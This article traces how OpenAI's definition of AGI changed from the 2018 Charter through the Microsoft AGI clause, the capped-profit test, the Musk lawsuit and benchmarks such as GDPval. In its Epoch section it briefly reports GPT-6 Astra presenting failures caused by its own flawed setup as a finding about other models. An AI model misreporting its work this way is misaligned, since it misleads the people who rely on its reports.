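# How OpenAI's definition of AGI has changed since 2018

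## What did OpenAI's 2018 Charter mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work or thought. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. The vagueness has had practical consequences at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, because the company built the term into its mission, governance and contracts, and has described AGI differently at different times.

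OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, and Elon Musk, who left the board in February 2018. By 2019 the laboratory needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's preferred commercial partner. After a reorganization in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the for-profit, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% and kept the right to appoint the for-profit's directors.

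OpenAI's Charter is a one-page statement of principles, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered on 10 April 2018. The sentence that states OpenAI's mission defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter doesn't add a test, a threshold or a list of the jobs that count.

### The wording, piece by piece

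A "highly autonomous" system takes a goal, plans the work and deals with unexpected problems along the way. The phrase excludes a tool that needs a person to direct and check each step, even if its output is excellent. It is unclear how much supervision "highly" allows, so a system that works alone for a week and then waits for a manager's approval might or might not qualify.

"Outperform humans" sets the bar above parity, but the Charter doesn't specify which humans. Other definitions are more precise. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a 2023 scale from Google DeepMind that runs from matching unskilled people to beating every skilled person. A system near either end of that scale could "outperform humans" in some sense. It is also unclear whether outperforming humans means doing better work or offering better value. If an AI drafted contracts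 slightly worse than a good lawyer's for a thousandth of the fee, many clients would choose the AI, even though someone comparing only the contracts would choose the lawyer. OpenAI faced the same choice of measure years later, when it built benchmarks of paid work.

The verb "outperform" describes what a system can do, so AGI in the Charter's sense could exist before employers used it much, and the definition does not require mass unemployment.

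The Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" makes the labor market the standard for AGI, so consciousness and scores on intelligence tests don't matter. Paid work such as plumbing, nursing and cooking counts, but unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, presumably doesn't. The word "most" is ambiguous, since it could mean more than half of all tasks, jobs, hours worked or wages paid.

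An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose an AI outperforms people at 80% of desk work, and desk work earns 40% of all wages. The AI also outperforms people at 10% of everything else, which earns the other 60%. Weighted by wages, its share of economically valuable work is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.38

or 38%. That is less than half, so the AI is not AGI. Count desk work alone and the figure is 80%, and the same AI passes easily.

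Even if the AI outperformed people at every desk task, the total would be 0.4 + 0.06, or 46%, which is still short of "most." With these numbers, an AI would have to do a fair amount of physical work to reach "most," which probably means robots.

The result also depends on the wider economy. If desk work earned 60% of wages, the original system would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 52%, and pass. If cheap AI then drove down pay for desk work until its share of wages fell back to 40%, the same system would score 38% and stop being AGI, even though it had become no worse. Fixing the wage shares at a base year would avoid this odd result, but the Charter doesn't specify one.

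The plain wording favors the broad count, which includes physical work, because "most economically valuable work" makes no exception for work done with the hands. Many people do want that exception, and some state it explicitly. METR, for example, uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of "non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that take months. That definition is clearer than OpenAI's but not equivalent to it.

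The Charter uses the plural "systems", which might let a collection of specialists count together, such as one that drives trucks and another that keeps the books. When OpenAI repeated the definition later, it usually used the singular, so a single system has to meet the definition on its own. The phrase "a highly autonomous system" appears on OpenAI's former corporate structure page, which CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quoted at length, and in a footnote to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, from December 2024. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to change the definition by switching to the singular.

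### What depended on the definition

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and under the Charter it would count that mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. Brockman said in a 2019 podcast, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure, quoted that remark. Its signatories, who included former OpenAI employees and several Nobel laureates, argued that building AGI was only ever a means to the mission, and that the nonprofit's legal duty was to the public.

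The Charter's most unusual commitment depends more on a precise definition of AGI than OpenAI's mission does. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. The details would be settled in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

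Companies rarely promise in advance to help a rival win, but OpenAI repeated its promise for years. When it announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors got nothing. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their own returns, and the paperwork had a warning about this in a large purple box at the top.

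But the sentence is loose as a trigger. The Charter doesn't specify who estimates the rival's odds, and "might be" leaves room to pick a different condition. Competitors are also badly placed to judge whether one another are "value-aligned". Above all, whether the condition is met depends on what "success" means. Imagine a rival with a 60% chance of automating nearly all desk work within two years and no prospect of useful robots for ten. OpenAI should stop competing and help if desk work alone counts, but the condition is far from met if all wages count and desk work earns 40% of them, as in the example above.

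Hedley and colleagues listed this "stop-and-assist" commitment among six safeguards that the restructuring put at risk, and noted that OpenAI had not said publicly whether the new company would honor it. A year later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement of how OpenAI intends to operate, did not include the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the new text with the Charter and noted the omission. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This would have developers cooperate while they continue to compete, whereas OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing.

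The definition also mattered for deciding whether AGI had arrived, a decision the Charter doesn't assign to anyone. OpenAI assigned it to the nonprofit's board on its old structure page, in a sentence that Gizmodo traced to June 2023: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." The board had six members when Gizmodo wrote. Fortune (2024) was still quoting the sentence in July 2024. A finding by the board that AGI had arrived would have had an immediate commercial effect, because under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft's licenses covered only pre-AGI technology. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", in testimony that Hedley and colleagues cite.

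A handful of directors would therefore have had to settle every question raised above, including which humans AGI must outperform and at which work, with a great deal of Microsoft's money depending on the answer. OpenAI's 2019 rules gave some protection against self-interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Deciding whether AGI had been reached looks like a clear case of such a conflict. But these rules did not make the definition any less vague. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) complained that a contract that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete" than the Charter's wording.

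OpenAI's structure page no longer includes the sentence about the board. It now describes the Foundation's directors and their powers of appointment, but does not specify who determines that AGI exists.

### The 2019 and 2023 descriptions

OpenAI did not stick to the Charter's wording in its own announcements. In July 2019, fifteen months after the Charter, Brockman announced Microsoft's investment in a post that described an AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master "more fields than any one human" (OpenAI, 2019). He compared it to "a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This description doesn't mention economic value, and "tool" is an odd word for what the Charter called "highly autonomous" systems.

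In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* restated OpenAI's mission and described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A 2024 copy of OpenAI's public About page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, used the same phrase in its mission statement. This is the loosest of the three definitions, because "generally" could mean in every area or in most cases, and "smarter" doesn't specify a measure. Some people had understood the Charter this way from the start. In 2018, The Next Web quoted the Charter's definition and told its readers that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people.

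The three descriptions pick out different machines. The systems in this table are invented.

| System | Charter, 2018 | World-expert mastery, 2019 | "Generally smarter", 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An all-round worker with a robot body, somewhat better than the typical employee at most paid jobs, expert in none | Meets it | Fails | Arguable |
| A consultant at world-expert level in more fields than any person, which only answers questions | Fails, for lack of autonomy | Meets it | Probably meets it |
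| The desk-work AI from the wage example, working unsupervised | Fails by wages, passes on desk work alone | Depends on how deep its expertise goes | Probably meets it |
| A fleet of specialist machines that together cover most paid work | Arguable in the plural, fails in the singular | Fails | Fails |

OpenAI did not steadily lower or raise its bar for AGI. The 2019 description requires much deeper knowledge than the Charter's but much less independence, which is why the robot worker and the consultant swap places between the first two columns. OpenAI could more easily claim to have met the 2023 definition, mainly because that claim would be harder to check.

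OpenAI also never announced that one description had replaced another, and it kept using the Charter's version in more formal documents. The structure page that gave the board its power used it in June 2023, four months after "generally smarter" appeared. The December 2024 footnote used it again, in a post arguing for a new corporate structure. But in the body of that post, OpenAI wrote that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system", which fits poorly with a definition that a system either meets or doesn't. The 2023 post had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI's lawyers used a looser description too. In an April 2025 court filing against Musk, which Hedley and colleagues quote in a footnote, they described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning work.

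Willison found that the Charter's definition had not changed since at least March 2019, the date of an archived copy. In August 2026, OpenAI's Charter page still carried the 2018 wording, including the promise to assist a rival. Four months earlier, Altman had published principles that mention AGI in the mission but do not define it. In an interview published the same week, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman was asked whether OpenAI has a formal definition of AGI. He answered, "We do have a formal definition," but did not give it, and went on to say that everyone has their own intuitions about what AGI is.

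## How did the Microsoft contracts define AGI, and why was the clause dropped?

Microsoft agreed in 2019 that its license to OpenAI's technology would not cover AGI. Over the next seven years, the two companies repeatedly changed what would count as AGI, who would decide whether it had been reached, and how much Microsoft would lose if it was.

| Version | Test for AGI | Who decides | What follows |
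|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter definition | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft's license does not cover AGI |
| 2023 | The Charter definition and, reportedly, the ability to generate about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI, by press accounts | Microsoft loses access to new technology, though reports conflict |
| October 2025 | No public text | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Research rights and revenue payments end, but rights to models and products run to 2032 |
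| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing, because fixed dates apply |

### 2019: the Charter's wording in a license

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment, it described AGI as a system that could master many fields at a world-expert level. The contract instead used the Charter's wording. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the contract puts the definition in the singular, as "a highly autonomous system". The 36-page agreement, an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, became public in early May 2026, about a week after the companies dropped the clause.

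The definition's use of the singular "system" matters more in a license than in a mission statement. If OpenAI had built a dozen specialist models that together outperformed people at most work, Microsoft could have argued that none of them met the definition on its own, and that it therefore kept its rights to all of them.

The clause fit the founders' concern about who would control AGI. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a September 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, warned Musk that the structure they were discussing could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Limiting the license to "pre-AGI technologies" kept a corporate investor from gaining the same control.

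OpenAI also needed the money. In a 2020 text message to Musk, another of the exhibits in The Verge's list, Altman said that OpenAI couldn't rival Google's DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft offered the best way to get them "with the least compromise". The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about what they were giving up, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

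Musk testified in April 2026 that early discussions had the whole for-profit arm ceasing to exist once AGI was "figured out", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The contract with Microsoft was much milder, since reaching AGI would have limited a license without ending the company.

### 2023: capped profit and "sufficient AGI"

The $100 billion figure comes from OpenAI's unusual deal with its investors. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, it limited how much investors could earn, an arrangement known as capped profit. The Verge reported in 2019 that the limit was 100 times the investment. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that.

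The cap let OpenAI raise money without promising investors the full value of AGI, which Altman thought might be almost unlimited. An August 2018 term sheet among the trial exhibits advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The limit of 100 times is still generous, since it gives $1 billion of early investment a claim to as much as $100 billion.

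The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had tied their definition of AGI to these capped returns in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

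By WIRED's account, the contract had two tests, the Charter definition and a profit test called "sufficient AGI". The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* also described the profit test as an addition to a requirement that systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. To meet the profit test, OpenAI's systems had to be able to generate $100 billion in profits, but they didn't need to have done so already. Many people summarized this as "AGI means $100 billion in profits", which is wrong because it leaves out both the Charter definition and the distinction between being able to generate the profits and having generated them.

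Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the figure meant annual profits, but it noted that its writer could not open the original article. On that reading, OpenAI, which had never made a profit, would stay tied to Microsoft "basically forever".

These readings give very different results. Suppose, as an invented case, that OpenAI's systems begin to earn $15 billion of profit a year and never do any better:

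- If OpenAI must actually earn the money and can add up the years, it needs 100 ÷ 15, or about 6.7 years.
- If it must earn $100 billion in a single year, it never gets there.
- If its systems only need the *ability* to generate $100 billion in total, a credible forecast could be enough on the first day.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If it earned $15 billion a year from then on, it would reach $100 billion in 2035. But Microsoft (2025) described the contract that January as running through 2030. To reach $100 billion by then, OpenAI would have had to earn $50 billion in each of 2029 and 2030. If the test had required actual earnings, the contract would probably have expired before OpenAI could meet it, so the test threatened Microsoft only because a forecast might satisfy it.

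A forecast is also much easier to dispute than a set of accounts. Someone would still have had to judge how fast sales would grow, what computing would cost, and whether competitors would push prices down, even though the $100 billion figure looked precise.

The reports also conflict on what Microsoft stood to lose. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But The Information later reported that OpenAI could move to cut off access if its board decided that AGI had arrived. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, likewise wrote that before October 2025 Microsoft would have lost its rights once AGI was reached. The companies' own wording favors this second account. When they revised the deal that October, they announced that Microsoft's rights "now" included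 models built after AGI, which suggests that the rights had not included them before.

### October 2025: the expert panel

By 2025 AGI no longer seemed like a fantasy, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company. The negotiations took nearly a year. Nolan (2025) reported in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that OpenAI's power to decide alone when it had reached AGI looked like possible leverage, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early on the basis of one high-performing model.

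OpenAI reportedly considered invoking the clause over a coding agent, an AI that writes and tests software largely by itself. A very good coding agent might support an impressive profit forecast, but it should have failed the Charter's test because programming is a small part of all paid work. Even a weak declaration of AGI could have hurt Microsoft, though, because the company would have had to plan products while disputing whether it could keep using the models in them.

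The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October reduced this risk in two ways. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would lose much less if the panel confirmed one, because it kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

Some rights still depended on the panel. Microsoft's access to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The technology writer Siegler puts this share at 20% in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*. If OpenAI had annual sales of $40 billion, a hypothetical figure, it would owe Microsoft $8 billion a year.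 OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to get AGI verified early, and Microsoft had an equally strong reason to want the panel to be slow and skeptical.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power, though OpenAI described those limits as far above what leading models used at the time.

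Under the published terms, the panel of experts would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so OpenAI still controlled the timing and the panel had something closer to a veto. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies hadn't named the experts, published their criteria or explained what AGI meant. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made it clear on a podcast together that they did not share a definition.

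The announcement was also unclear on a smaller point. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models, would last "until" AGI. It isn't clear whether that meant the day OpenAI declared AGI or the day the panel confirmed it, which could have been months apart.

Nolan considered the panel a win for Microsoft. She quoted the analyst Zeus Kerravala, who thought Microsoft had traded exclusivity in cloud computing, which it was struggling to provide anyway, for "technological certainty and long-term IP access".

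Four months later, in February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft put out a joint statement to show that their own deal still stood. According to OpenAI (2026), neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had changed. The statement did not repeat the definition.

### April 2026: dates replace AGI

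The clause lasted two more months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still ran through 2032, but it was no longer exclusive. Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. The announcement did not mention AGI.

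If payments continue regardless of what OpenAI builds, building AGI can't end them. Willison took the phrase to mean that the AGI clause was over. Field drew the same conclusion, adding that the panel was gone and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI. Brockman has also said that no contractual trigger remains.

Siegler thinks OpenAI gave up the clause, which might have freed it from large payments, so that it could sell its models through Amazon's cloud. That cloud was the only one larger than Microsoft's, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic was winning business there. Microsoft had threatened to sue over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. The new terms allowed OpenAI to serve all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear first on Microsoft's.

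In return, Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would stop its income before 2030. As a large shareholder, it also stood to gain if OpenAI sold more through Amazon. The limit on total payments helped OpenAI, which was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. The April announcement did not give the amount, but Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reported $38 billion.

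*OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, an issue of Alex Heath's AI industry newsletter Sources, concluded that for OpenAI, more computing power from companies like Amazon was "clearly worth more than whatever AGI meant". That fits the terms well, though the right to declare AGI had also lost much of its value in October, once Microsoft could keep post-AGI models and outside experts had to agree to any declaration.

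### Did the clause improve the definition?

The contracts arguably made OpenAI's definition of AGI easier to check. Disagreement over a vague contract can cost billions of dollars, unlike disagreement over a vague mission statement, so Microsoft had good reason to demand something that people could check. Its negotiations with OpenAI produced the profit figure and the panel. The panel would also have given outsiders a formal role in testing a claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI, but the April agreement removed that role without replacing it.

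Critics thought the clause was more likely to end in court. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that such opaque terms made a dispute almost inevitable, and Sources called the panel "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit". For example, if OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had agreed by a narrow majority, Microsoft could have objected that the experts ignored physical work. A judge would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means, with billions of dollars a year at stake.

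The critics have the better argument, because neither the profit test nor the panel made the Charter's wording clearer. A company could pass the profit test with one very popular product that wasn't general, and a general system could fail it if competition kept prices near cost. The panel gave the decision to new people, but the companies never published the standard the panel was supposed to apply. Both companies had the money, the lawyers and good reason to write a workable test, yet they settled on dates instead. This suggests that neither valued the existing test very highly, though it doesn't prove that a workable one is impossible, since OpenAI may have cared more about reaching Amazon's customers.

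### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had raised the question in court two years earlier. His 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reproduced, alleged that OpenAI had already reached "the threshold of AGI" with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and had then kept the technology closed for profit. If Musk was right, Microsoft never had the right to license GPT-4.

Musk's best evidence came from Microsoft's own scientists, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. But "incomplete" is a serious problem for his argument, because the contract had no category for partial AGI. GPT-4 also fell well short of the Charter definition. It could write a decent essay or a short program when asked, but it could not do most paid jobs independently.

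The case against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft reached a jury in April 2026 and depended on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. AGI was central to that purpose, but The Information found that the trial mostly avoided discussing it directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers stopped both sides from going into detail about AGI's dangers. She told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and said the issue was whether there had been "a breach of charitable trust".

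An advisory jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The trial put the 2019 definition on the public record but ended without a ruling on whether GPT-4, or any later OpenAI model, met it.

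## How has OpenAI tried to measure progress toward AGI?

In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders showed employees a five-level scale of progress toward AGI. At the time, the company's contract with Microsoft still treated AGI as something OpenAI either had or hadn't built. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* described a test for each level. These tests differ from the shorter descriptions in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, which came from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced.

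| Level | Name | OpenAI's short description | Test that Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Conversational language | Conversing as the AI of 2024 could |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Taking actions | Acting on a user's behalf for several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Aiding in invention | Coming up with new innovations |
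| 5 | Organizations | Doing the work of an organization | The same |

OpenAI told staff that it was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Its executives and other senior leaders had written the levels, considered them a work in progress, and might adjust them based on feedback from employees, investors and the board.

The differences in wording matter most at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, a program that books a restaurant table takes an action, but working for several days is a much harder test. At Level 4, a system could aid in invention, as a good laboratory assistant does, without inventing anything itself.

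AGI does not appear on OpenAI's scale for tracking AI progress. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked whether the company would claim AGI at Level 4, Level 5 or a future Level 6, and suspected that the vagueness suited it. Axios doubted that "reasoning" would be any easier to define than AGI.

### The draft paper

By September 2024, OpenAI's researchers had expanded the scale into a draft paper, which WIRED saw and reported on in 2025. They kept five levels but changed the tests. Level 1 was now an AI that uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. Level 2 covered more advanced tasks, including some that would take a trained expert about an hour. Researchers can time an expert, so this test is easier to check than a comparison with someone who has a doctorate.

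The researchers declined to define AGI, which they considered too vague and too binary. This was an awkward position for OpenAI to publish because its contract with Microsoft let it declare that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft could have disputed any declaration by quoting OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI did not publish the draft. Some of WIRED's sources attributed this to the talks with Microsoft, and others to OpenAI's technical standards. Both could have played a part, though OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect the partnership.

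### What a scale changes

A yes-or-no definition of AGI suits a contract or a promise that requires action once AGI is reached. It is a poor way to report progress because the answer stays no for years before it changes. With a scale, OpenAI could announce that it had moved from Level 1 to Level 2 without triggering any of those obligations.

Altman made a similar case in a Bloomberg interview in January 2025, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* summarized. He called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said of the five levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would show more specifically where the technology stood.

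If people could reasonably put AGI at any of the five levels, the scale can't show whether AGI has been achieved. Each level is also a yes-or-no test defined in vague terms, so someone still has to decide what counts as an innovation or how often an agent may fail.

In the same interview, Altman mentioned that an OpenAI model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles for which the organizers had set 85% as a pass. PYMNTS wrote in its headline that the model "Passes AGI Threshold", the sort of verdict Altman was trying to avoid. The test now has two further versions, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name, released in September 2026, scores at least 95% on all three.

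### Objections to the levels, and DeepMind's alternative

Level 5, the top of OpenAI's scale, arguably goes well past AGI. No person could design, build and sell cars alone, so an AI that did all the work of a carmaker would be far more capable than any person, which is what superintelligence usually means. But a taxi firm is also an organization, and running one doesn't take exceptional ability. OpenAI's short description of Level 5 covers both kinds of organization. Level 4 may go past AGI too, if the innovations are ones that people have tried and failed to produce.

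The order of the levels is also doubtful. Many people without doctorates work unsupervised for days, and many inventors would be bad at running a company. An AI could reach Level 4 before it was reliable at Level 3, which had more or less happened by late 2026.

Google DeepMind's scale from November 2023 is more consistent. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, ranked AI by how it compares with people at most non-physical tasks:

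- **Level 1, Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- **Level 2, Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Level 3, Expert:** at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Level 4, Exceptional:** at least at the 99th percentile.
- **Level 5, Superhuman:** better than everyone, which they equate with superintelligence.

These levels can't come in the wrong order, because each one sets a higher threshold on the same measure. Morris and colleagues also treated autonomy separately, so a system doesn't move up a level just because its users let it act alone. They put the September 2023 version of ChatGPT at Level 1.

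DeepMind's paper "Levels of AGI" matches the Charter definition most closely to Level 4 of its scale, and many other definitions of AGI to Level 2. But the Charter doesn't specify which humans AGI must outperform, so an AI that beat 60% of skilled workers at most tasks might meet the Charter definition and still only reach Level 2.

DeepMind's scale is hard to apply because nobody has percentile scores for most of what people do. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that placing systems on it with confidence would require a standard benchmark. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers returned to the problem and proposed a list of the mental abilities an AGI should match, as a basis for tests.

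### GDPval: testing AI on paid work

OpenAI's most direct attempt to measure "economically valuable work" is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a benchmark based on the kind of work that professionals do for pay. It covers 44 occupations that have large total wages and are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of each occupation's tasks are digital. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output.

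Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on average on each comparison. The blinding wasn't perfect, because Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, occasionally included its name in its work. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so the score partly reflects personal taste.

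The best model in the first round was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The experts judged its work as good as the professional's, or better, in 47.6% of comparisons. That sounds like a near tie, but it overstates the AI's position, because the score counts ties as successes. Suppose two equally good workers tie 20% of the time. Each then wins 40% and loses 40%, so each scores

40% + 20% = 60%

and 47.6% would be some way short of equality.

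Later models did much better. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, won or tied 74.1% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless nearly half were ties. On these tasks, that model probably did outperform experienced professionals. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra nine months later, it published results on dozens of tests, but not on GDPval.

### What GDPval leaves out

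GDPval doesn't cover manual work. Its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, while all US wages come to more than $10 trillion, so an AI that did all of those jobs perfectly would still fall well short of "most" work by wages. A high score suggests that a model would be good at similar desk work in other occupations, but it isn't evidence of how well the model would do at nursing or plumbing.

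OpenAI may never have meant its definition of AGI to include physical work. Morris and colleagues took the closure of the company's robotics team in 2021 as a sign that it didn't. This is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018, since a company can give up on robots because they are difficult or expensive. The choice of digital occupations for GDPval is also weak evidence, because Patwardhan and colleagues listed the lack of physical tasks as a limitation.

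The benchmark also barely tests autonomy. Each request contains everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants, ask a colleague for a missing file, or notice that the request makes no sense. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it performed worse.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues against OpenAI's approach of choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas. Its own test covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. That is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but OpenAI's approach is better for the Charter definition, which is about most paid work.

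### Evidence from outside OpenAI

AI models have done much worse on other tests of paid work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees.

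*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task, so the score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the jobs. The unmet 35% of the requirements may well be the harder part.

One trial experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models shows the kind of judgment it lacked. It allowed the models too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them. A manager would worry more about an employee who did this than about one who got stuck, because the report would look finished.

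The test is small, and one research group's work isn't typical of the economy. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one attempt, and this makes the average look slightly worse. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, including the two that led Epoch's overall index of AI capability. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

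The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI system's success rate rose from 2.5% of projects to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

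Scores are higher on Agents' Last Exam, which covers 55 non-physical occupations. Its tasks also come from projects that experts had completed, but they are graded objectively, without human judges, according to its announcement, quoted in *AI #172*. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost.

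The form of the test probably explains much of the gap. Models do better when someone else has defined the task than when they have to use judgment, a pattern Hong and colleagues saw within Epoch's own tasks. The Charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, so the tests in which AI has to work out how to do a job are closer to its definition. On that evidence, AI in late 2026 outperformed professionals at many well-specified desk tasks but did not meet the Charter definition.

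Claude Fable 5.2 arguably also fell just short of a much easier definition, which requires a system to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that it "almost" met this standard, but still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also pointed out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

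### Where late-2026 systems fall on the Five Levels

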